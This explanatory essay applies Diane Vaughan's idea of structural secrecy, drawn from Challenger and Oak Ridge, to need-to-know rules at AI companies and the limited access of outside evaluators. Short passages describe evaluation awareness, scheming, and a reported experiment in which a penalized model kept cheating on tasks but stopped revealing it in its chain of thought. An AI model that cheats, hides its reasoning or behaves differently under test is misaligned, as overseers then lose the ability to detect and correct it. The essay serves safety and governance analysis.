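# Compartmentalization inside AI developers and the limits on outside evaluators' access

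## Structural secrecy and the people who test AI models

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary structure unintentionally keeps people from knowing what others in or around the organization know. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in January 1986 after engineers had warned against it.

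The companies that build the most capable AI systems compartmentalize information, so that each person sees only the part approved for them. They usually do this through a need-to-know rule, which gives access only to people whose task requires it. They also limit what they publish and what outside testers may see. Many of these restrictions have good security reasons, but they may also keep knowledge of a hazard from the people who decide whether to release a model or keep running it. Whether that amounts to structural secrecy depends on what the term covers. Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the Challenger case.

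### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber-like O-rings in a joint of one of its solid rocket boosters had failed to seal, and hot gas escaped. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F.

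The engineers had known of trouble with the seals for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found that since December 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and engineers who took the boosters apart found that hot gas had blown past a main seal and blackened the grease behind it. The Commission also describes bench tests that Thiokol then ran. At 100°F a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that a joint failure would be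 "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a team to work only on that problem.

On the evening before the launch, 34 people discussed the forecast cold by teleconference from Thiokol's plant in Utah, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F. NASA managers criticized the analysis. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, four Thiokol managers overruled the engineers, and the company then recommended launching.

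Very little of this reached higher management. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. William Lucas, Marshall's director, knew that people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch, but he had seen the signed reversal and passed nothing on. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the manager of the shuttle program, told the Commission's chairman that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Three of them also did not know that Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters in mid-1985, after finding severe seal erosion, and had then waived it for six consecutive flights.

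Press accounts, following the Commission's report, described managers who knew the danger, gambled to keep the schedule and broke reporting rules to do it. Vaughan at first believed this too. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that she chose Challenger as a case of organizational misconduct and gave up that hypothesis in the thirteenth month of work, after checking the most controversial of the alleged rule violations against NASA's own procedures and finding that the managers had followed them. The Commission took "waiving" a constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded the outcome of an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster paperwork had astonished the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, but Vaughan found it on the paperwork for other shuttle components too. The engineers who opposed this launch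 had themselves certified the boosters as fit to fly, flight after flight.

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, also notes that every launch had a morning and an afternoon window, and that forecasters expected temperatures between 40 and 50 degrees that afternoon. Managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited a few hours. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct.

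Vaughan's evidence about what the managers believed is strong, but their motives seem less settled. The Commission also found that Marshall's management tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and that Thiokol's management reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Managers could have done both while following the rules. Boisjoly, who read Vaughan's manuscript before publication, objected, "You make us sound like puppets." But structural secrecy can exist even if some managers were to blame. It requires only that ordinary arrangements were enough to keep the people at the top from understanding the danger, and there is good evidence that they were.

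### What the term means

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan defines structural secrecy as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". She contrasts it with individual secrecy, in which people break rules to hide information. In *System Effects*, she later defines structural secrecy more narrowly, as the way structure and dependence on others for information "obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight".

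In Vaughan's account, everyone at NASA knew that the O-rings were being damaged, but the seriousness of the damage was not communicated. The Commission put more weight on facts that were never passed on. Both happened. Jesse Moore, the top official for space flight, had heard about seal erosion at a review in July 1985, but not about the engineers' worry over cold. The difference matters because an investigator who only checks who received which document will notice when a fact wasn't passed on, but will miss cases where people received the fact without learning how serious it was.

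Structural secrecy comes partly from size. As an organization divides its work among units, ranks and sites, people in one part stop seeing what people in another part do. Specialists also develop a language that outsiders misread. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same failure category as the booster joint, and "catastrophe" was an official label in that system. Vaughan argues that NASA's managers and engineers would therefore have read Boisjoly's memo as routine. People do stop being alarmed by a word that appears in hundreds of files, but her argument is probably too generous to the managers and engineers, since Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which no form required.

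The teleconference had the same problem on a smaller scale, and nobody had to lie to cause it. Some participants with relevant knowledge kept quiet out of deference to rank, or because they had not worked on the boosters recently. While Thiokol's people were off the line, nobody at the other two sites could hear that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected a cancellation, or that the senior decision-maker at Marshall was already listing whom to call to stop the launch.

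A warning also loses detail as it moves up through an organization's reports and routines. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a formal and deliberately adversarial process with four tiers. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top tier, the material had been cut to two pages and was covered in ten minutes.

The Presidential Commission documented one such loss closely. On 8 February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis of seal damage so far and for the first time named low temperature as a factor, though it still called the condition acceptable. The top-level review on 21 February included a single reference to O-ring damage, again as acceptable, and none to temperature. Ordinary summarizing is enough to explain why the fact that would matter most a year later was left out.

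Reporting rules also kept information from managers. In 1983 NASA cut the list of problems that project offices had to report to the shuttle program's management. The safety director who submitted the change later said it was meant to streamline the system. Throughout 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent the program's management none of its monthly problem reports. The Presidential Commission wrote that Moore was "not being intentionally deceived" but was "obviously misled", a finding close to Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. Requiring more reporting does not always solve the problem. Vaughan points out that when rules distribute information widely, people can receive so much paper that they don't read it.

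A warning can also seem weaker because of the events around it. When one damaged flight was followed by several clean ones, NASA's engineers got a mixed signal. The cold-weather damage of January 1985 seemed like a freak event that was unlikely to happen again soon in Florida. When erosion began to appear on every flight later that year, the engineers took its regularity as proof that they understood the joint.

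Vaughan calls structural secrecy common to all organizations and does not treat it as sufficient to cause a disaster. In her explanation, it combined with the booster team's growing acceptance of damage, which she calls the normalization of deviance, and a workplace culture in which cost and schedule were part of everyone's judgment. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, compares NASA with American air traffic control, which has also lived with deadlines and short funding but has mostly stayed safe. One difference she identifies is that aircraft are a standardized technology, whereas the shuttle was experimental. Structural secrecy inside a company therefore means that people outside the team closest to a problem are less likely to step in than one would expect from the organization chart, but it does not mean that a disaster will follow.

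### Regulators who depend on the regulated

NASA did employ people to catch such problems, and it also had outside overseers. Vaughan traces their failure to two conditions, autonomy and interdependence. Autonomy means the regulated organization is a separate body, so outsiders need its cooperation to discover or investigate hazards. Interdependence means the regulator and the regulated organization each control something the other needs, such as money or information, so confrontation hurts both.

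The internal safety staff had access but lacked independence. At Marshall, the director of quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. NASA's chief engineer, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. According to the Presidential Commission, one of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The internal safety organization also relied on NASA for its budget and authority, as Vaughan notes, and could not run its own tests to challenge what the engineers told it.

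NASA's outside overseer, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, was independent, but it inspected only at long intervals, and people brought it only the problems that NASA's engineers had already defined as serious. Any checker in this position is least likely to hear about the hazards it could help with most, which are those the engineers have misjudged as minor.

Aggressive questioning at the Flight Readiness Review did not solve the problem either, because reviewers, as Vaughan puts it, "could only challenge what was presented to them". She argues that the Presidential Commission was dependent in the same way. It had three months, so it relied on staff investigators, who conducted 160 interviews and briefed the members on what to pursue. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission heard public testimony from only seven, all of whom opposed the launch. If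 Vaughan is correct, the Commission misunderstood part of what happened even though it had the right to demand every relevant document.

NASA's later history is the best evidence that dependence matters. The Commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all safety work at NASA. NASA created the office without the direct authority, and the safety offices at its centers still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Engineers had long judged foam strikes acceptable, as they had O-ring erosion. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the investigating board, found structural secrecy at NASA again. Two accidents at one agency are a small sample, but NASA had tried to fix the problem in between and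 had left the safety offices' dependence largely unchanged.

### Three situations and three questions

"The people in charge did not know" can describe three different situations. Structural secrecy applies to the first, in which somebody knew of the hazard but the decision-makers did not, as with Thiokol's engineers and the four senior officials on the morning of the launch. In the second, somebody hid the hazard on purpose, as much of the public believed Marshall's managers had done, and in the third, nobody knew of it.

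The boundaries are not always sharp. After the accident, two investigators for the Commission, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against O-ring damage for all the shuttle's launches and found a conclusive link. The numbers were already in the files. Marshall's director of quality assurance said that, assembled properly, the data "jumps off the page". Before the accident, nobody knew the pattern, although each figure was known to someone. This is best treated as a hazard nobody knew of, though an organization can cause such ignorance by scattering the information.

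These situations call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter a person from hiding a hazard, but it will not restore a line that someone accidentally left out of a summary. Better reporting channels will pass information about a known hazard up the organization, but they will not help with a hazard that no test has yet revealed, which requires more testing and research.

AI companies restrict information deliberately, which was mostly not so in NASA's case. Somebody writes the need-to-know rule and decides who gets "read in", or formally admitted to a restricted project and its information. Vaughan's term covers effects that nobody intends, but it can still apply to a deliberate rule, depending on the rule's purpose. If a company walls off a project to protect it from thieves and thereby also keeps a safety researcher from learning of a fault, it has produced structural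 secrecy with respect to the fault. The term does not cover a manager who invokes the same rule to hide the fault, although the two cases can look identical from outside.

For any given case, then, there are three things to establish:

1. Did someone hold the knowledge? A dated message or test result from before the event is the best evidence. A recollection from afterwards is weaker.
2. Did ordinary structure keep it from those deciding? This means following the route the warning took, or should have taken, and finding where it stopped or lost its force.
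3. Did the checkers depend on the checked to learn it? They did if they had no way to find the hazard through their own tests, documents or interviews.

The answers for Challenger are yes, largely yes, and yes. The second is only "largely" because Reinartz made a choice, though he and Vaughan regard it as within the rules.

Hindsight especially distorts the answer to the first question. Once investigators know the outcome, they pick out the documents that pointed to it, and a memo that was one among hundreds looks like an alarm. Vaughan found that the Commission had read several documents this way. Hindsight could also distort how we read the warnings that OpenAI missed before the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

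### How developers test a model, and who else does

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training begins with pretraining, when software adjusts the weights until the model becomes good at predicting text and other data. In later stages, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and the developer shapes how it behaves toward users. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is the main security argument for restricting access to them. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Testers read it for clues that the answer alone does not give.

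Developers test checkpoints during training, and more heavily toward the end. Their internal safety teams look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving users or evading controls. They also try to break the safeguards. Senior managers compare the results with the company's own written risk thresholds and decide whether to release the model. The company usually publishes a system card with the release, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. By then, staff may have been using the model for weeks or months. A developer's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets the model. Because of internal deployment, a hazard can matter well before anyone considers release.

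Testers of AI models face a problem that NASA's engineers did not, because a model, unlike an O-ring, may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Because of it, even a tester with a good test and honest colleagues can get the wrong result.

Several outside evaluators (people or organizations the developer does not employ) also test models or review safety claims. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in London, focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,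 also began as an AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025.

The developer largely sets the terms that affect what an evaluator can find. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some information or controls, and white-box access includes access to the model's internal workings. The testing window, the time between first access and the deadline for findings or the model's release, limits how much the evaluator can try. Reports may be redacted before publication to remove non-public information. A few evaluators have worked as embedded evaluators, inside the developer for a sustained period and with access close to an employee's.

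Internal safety teams are thus in roughly the same position as NASA's safety offices were, close to the work and employed by the organization they check. METR and Apollo Research are more like the advisory panel, but they lack its official oversight role and have no legal power to demand a checkpoint, a document or an interview. They usually learn that a new model exists when its developer tells them.

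## Need-to-know rules inside AI companies

AI companies use need-to-know rules to protect model weights, training methods, and findings that could do harm if misused, such as a new way to attack encryption. They are guarding against foreign governments, rival companies and their own employees.

Weights are files, so a company can keep them on a few well-defended servers. Most safety researchers can test a model without being able to copy it, so restricting access to the weights hides little about how the model behaves. But a training method or a dangerous finding can be short enough to explain in a conversation, so a company that wants to protect it has to control what employees say to each other. Employees also learn of hazards outside their own work through those conversations.

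### What a thief could gain

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief could retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. In a newsletter, RAND listed steps companies could take right away, including giving fewer people access to weights and setting up insider-threat programs.

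Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work to training methods and other technical know-how. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A country short of advanced chips could therefore make up for part of the shortage with stolen methods. It would still need engineers and a lot of hardware to use them, but the methods would help with every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one.

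The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about security risks from people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to theft, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties.

Insiders have stolen AI secrets. The US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking them for Chinese companies, as McKay recounts in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Rivals can also hire a company's staff. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, cites Meta's recruitment of OpenAI staff in 2025, reportedly with signing bonuses as high as nine figures. Someone who knows about only one project can't take the others to a competitor, so need-to-know rules protect a company's commercial lead as well as the public.

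### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting know-how, and it becomes stricter from the second level up.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the company divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
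| 1 | Amateurs | No compartments: any employee can read any team's work |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Compartments have codewords, access lists and their own nondisclosure agreements, and software enforces the boundaries |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive material requires more than one person's approval |
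| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Compartments have separate buildings and staff, and nobody works in two of the most sensitive ones |

The RAND paper illustrates these rules with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. Without any security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At security level 2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who gives her a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a sanitized summary, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged information. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content, and a security officer reviews the summary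 before it comes back to her on a removable drive.

This works for Dr. Chen because she knows what to ask. If the recipe had a dangerous side effect, a safety researcher who had never heard of it would have no reason to send a request, and the recipe's own team might not know who to warn. A summary can also leave out the important part, as the summaries for NASA's launch reviews did.

Monitoring causes a further problem. From level 3 up, software is used to detect people who request material from many compartments, as a spy would. A researcher trying to identify a hazard by piecing together several teams' work would make much the same requests.

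Some security measures should help safety, though. Level 2 includes channels and protection for whistleblowers. Level 4 includes mandatory vacations and job rotation, so that a stand-in may notice irregularities. Access logs would also help an investigator find out later who knew about a hazard.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to productivity, collaboration and organizational culture. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI safety. The group probably gave little thought to the chance that a compartment would hide a fault in the model.

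### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind ties its commitments directly to RAND's levels. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted ASL-3, a security standard from its own scale, meant to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic began requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. It did not promise that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company.

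OpenAI has committed more generally to security that increases with its models' capabilities and covers insider threats and physical security. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, it described isolated testing environments and additional monitoring for its more capable models in 2026.

These promises all set a minimum standard for how well a company guards its secrets, but none limits how many of its own staff it may exclude.

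Actual security has sometimes fallen short. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) cites a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model that April as a sign that the company could not yet safeguard dangerous capabilities. Level 5 security is even further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centers, focuses on the buildings, hardware and staff that companies would have to start planning now to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The strictest compartments therefore mostly don't exist yet, and companies still have time to decide how warnings from inside them will reach people outside.

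### Information tenting at OpenAI

The most detailed account of need-to-know rules at an AI company comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 on an OpenAI policy called "information tenting". Only employees admitted to a project can see its code or data, as SiliconANGLE recounts in *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

The policy also covers conversations. In 2024, OpenAI was developing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under the codename Strawberry. People working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, and McKay adds that this applied in shared office spaces. Even senior staff could lack access to a project, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Around the same time, OpenAI put fingerprint scanners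 on some rooms and moved its most sensitive technology to computers that never connect to the internet.

Some employees found the rules almost unworkable. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later began briefing more people on only the particular things they needed to know.

All these outlets rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, so their reports count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI did not dispute the general account. It told reporters that the changes were part of a wider investment in security and were not a response to any specific incident.

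Fear of spies, leaks and poaching explains tenting better than the press's account, which connected the policy with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Tenting does little against distillation, because any customer can collect answers from a public product. OpenAI had also started tightening its rules the summer before that release.

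The later loosening must have made work easier and may have made hazards easier to spot. But somebody still had to decide in advance who needed a piece of information. A manager can do that fairly well for planned work, but can't know which outsider would recognize a hazard that nobody has thought of.

Some testimony suggests that this hurt OpenAI's safety work. In April 2025 an anonymous former employee described details of safety procedures as "very siloed", even for people working at the company, and said they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was responsible. The complaint is serious because staff who don't know what their employer has promised cannot notice when it breaks the promise. But it comes from only one person, and tenting may not have been the cause.

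Fast growth could have had the same effect. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including communication and reporting structures. In Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, he recalls receiving about ten emails in all, because nearly everything ran on the messaging service Slack. He also described several Slack workspaces with different permissions. An employee could miss a warning because of a security rule or because it appeared in a channel they did not follow, and Vaughan's term covers both cases.

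Evidence from other companies is thinner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that the company limited how many people knew its most valuable training techniques. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek makes employees hand in their passports. This shows how far a company may go to keep know-how from leaving, but not what its employees may tell each other. Nobody at Anthropic or Google DeepMind seems to have complained publicly of siloed safety procedures as the former OpenAI employee did, possibly because their arrangements are better or their staff are more discreet.

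### An illustration with three facts

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly need-to-know rules can make a hazard hard to see. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and only someone who knows three facts can recognize a certain hazard. The facts, each fairly harmless by itself, might be that a training method accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, that the model will soon run unattended on the company's servers, and that the monitoring software there relies on the model's own reports.

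Suppose also that knowing one fact makes an employee no more or less likely to know another. If half the staff know each fact, one in eight (½ × ½ × ½) know all three, which is 125 people. If a tenth know each fact, one in a thousand know all three, so on average one person can recognize the hazard, and there is a 37% chance that nobody can. Cutting access to each fact by a factor of five therefore cuts the average number of people who can recognize the hazard by a factor of 125.

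More generally, if a hazard depends on *k* facts, each known to a share *p* of *N* employees, about *N* × *p*ᵏ people can see it. A hazard visible from a single fact would still have 100 potential witnesses under the stricter rule. Compartments are therefore most likely to hide hazards that arise from several teams' combined work.

This model leaves out conversation, which changes the result greatly. If the 1,000 employees work in 100 teams of ten, tell their teammates everything, and a tenth of the staff know each fact, the chance that someone on a team knows a given fact is about 65%, and the chance that the team can assemble all three is about 28%. About 28 teams could then see the hazard. Real teammates tend to know the same things, so the true number would be lower. Even so, conversation can undo much of the effect of restricting documents, and tenting restricts conversation as well.

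The model also leaves out people cleared for everything. If ten safety reviewers could see inside every compartment, the number of people who know all three facts would rise from about one to about eleven, and the company would be adding only ten people to each compartment. But those ten would be the most valuable targets for a spy, and they would need enough time and expertise to connect the facts, which nobody at NASA had done with the O-ring data.

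In practice, access to one fact is also correlated with access to the others. If the three facts belong to one project, the people on that project probably know all of them. If they belong to three compartments that are not allowed to share staff, as at RAND's level 5, no ordinary employee knows all three.

### The green water at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was strictly compartmentalized. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that his rule was that people should know everything they needed to do their own jobs and nothing else.

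Richard Feynman was a young physicist at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. His 1975 talk "Los Alamos from Below" describes the effect of the need-to-know rule at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories were separating out uranium-235, the form of uranium that the bomb needed. As the Army intended, the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know what they were making.

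The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos because he thought the plant would never get its measurements right otherwise. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in water, under the worst conditions, less than one kilogram is enough. Radiation from the reaction could kill the people nearby, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

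Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Segrè survey the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups calculated how much uranium could safely come together. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. He told the officers that the staff could not follow safety rules they did not understand. On Oppenheimer's advice, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. A colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the staff set up groups to make their own calculations.

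Feynman was a practised storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so he may have polished the dialogue. The historian Peter Galison's *Feynman's War* (1998) supports the core of the story, that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to advise on safety and worked out recommendations for storing uranium at different levels of enrichment. The danger was also real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. The plant's staff knew the physics by then, so knowledge did not remove the risk, but they could not have tried to manage it without that knowledge.

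This is close to the three-facts case. The workers knew how they handled the solution, the Army knew how much uranium the plant would hold, and the physicists at Los Alamos knew what water does to neutrons. Nobody was hiding anything from the workers out of malice. The Army believed it had checked, which made it less likely to ask anyone else. A visitor who knew the physics and could see what the workers were doing saved the plant.

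The Manhattan Project is also a good argument for compartments. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work fairly freely, which helped them solve hard problems quickly. But one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments inside the laboratory would have slowed the work, but Fuchs might well have had less to pass on.

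### The case for secrecy, and the cryptography findings

Theft of weights is practically irreversible. A company that discovers a fault in its own model can withdraw or retrain it, but it cannot do either with a stolen copy. A hostile government or criminal group that obtained the model could remove its safeguards and undo much of the company's safety work. People who want AI companies to be careful therefore have reason to want them to keep secrets too. Compartments reduce the number of employees worth bribing or threatening, and they limit what a spy inside the company can steal.

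The argument is even stronger for findings that people could use directly as weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another that worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them was useful to cryptographers and did little harm.

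The companies treated their later discoveries differently from earlier ones. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

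VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but an attacker who learned the methods could start work at once, while replacing encryption takes years. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to newer standards over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

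This secret also reached people with the power to act, so it was not structural secrecy with respect to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government, but outsiders can't judge how promptly because the companies are withholding the dates. According to VandeHei, they and Google informed both the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in private talks that had been going on since the summer. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations to change their encryption.

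The public warning was useful even without the secret, because an engineer can replace an old encryption method without knowing how to break it. Secrecy does much more harm when people can't act without the details, as at Oak Ridge, where the staff had to understand the danger to handle thousands of containers safely.

The drawbacks would grow if the government went further. The NSA is considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and would give the agency a first look at significant findings, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, but the joint statement mentions no pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company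 had agreed. One of the two sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. He is probably right that the United States cannot keep mathematics to itself for long. But even a year's delay would make the effort worthwhile while banks, hospitals and governments are changing their encryption.

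The more serious objection is that clearance rules would leave fewer people able to use the strongest AI models to look for undiscovered weaknesses in the newer encryption standards, just as much of the world starts to depend on them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that these standards do not share the weaknesses found so far. They also point out that cryptographers come to trust such standards by repeatedly trying and failing to break them.

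## Commercial secrecy and models used only inside the company

AI companies also keep secrets that would be of little use to a spy or a criminal. A company has a security reason to withhold something if an attacker could do harm with it, and a commercial reason if a rival could profit from it or if publishing it would embarrass the company. Both reasons usually apply to a new training method, so a company can honestly describe a commercial secret as a security measure. But a paper reporting that the company's own model performs badly would give an attacker little help, so security rarely explains a decision not to publish it.

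### Unpublished research

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, which has given Google a commercial reason to publish less.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work in which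 Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and gave other companies a chance to fix flaws before publishing them.

Delaying a paper by six months does very little harm to safety if the paper is about making training cheaper, but more if it reports a fault in a model, because companies replace their models so often that the warning may arrive after customers have moved on to the next one. Nobody has shown that DeepMind held back a paper about a dangerous fault. But if companies tend to publish their successes and withhold disappointing results, outsiders will overestimate how well safety techniques work, and so will researchers at rival companies who copy them.

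### Gaps in system cards

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed the sources of its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The other leading American companies now leave most of these details out of their system cards.

Outsiders can look for hazards without knowing a model's size, but knowing how it was trained matters more. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment in which they penalized a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Anyone who reads a chain of thought to look for misbehavior therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalized the model for what it wrote there. A company could disclose this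 in one sentence of a system card, which would be of little use to anyone trying to steal its methods.

Developers sometimes publish the entire system card after releasing the product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company still had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A week earlier, a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" and said that Google had tested the model before release. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch. Both companies presumably had the test results when they decided to release, but customers and outside researchers had to rely on the companies' assurances during the weeks without a card.

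### The agreements for departing staff

Former employees know a lot about a company and no longer need its goodwill, so they are among the people most likely to give a warning. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

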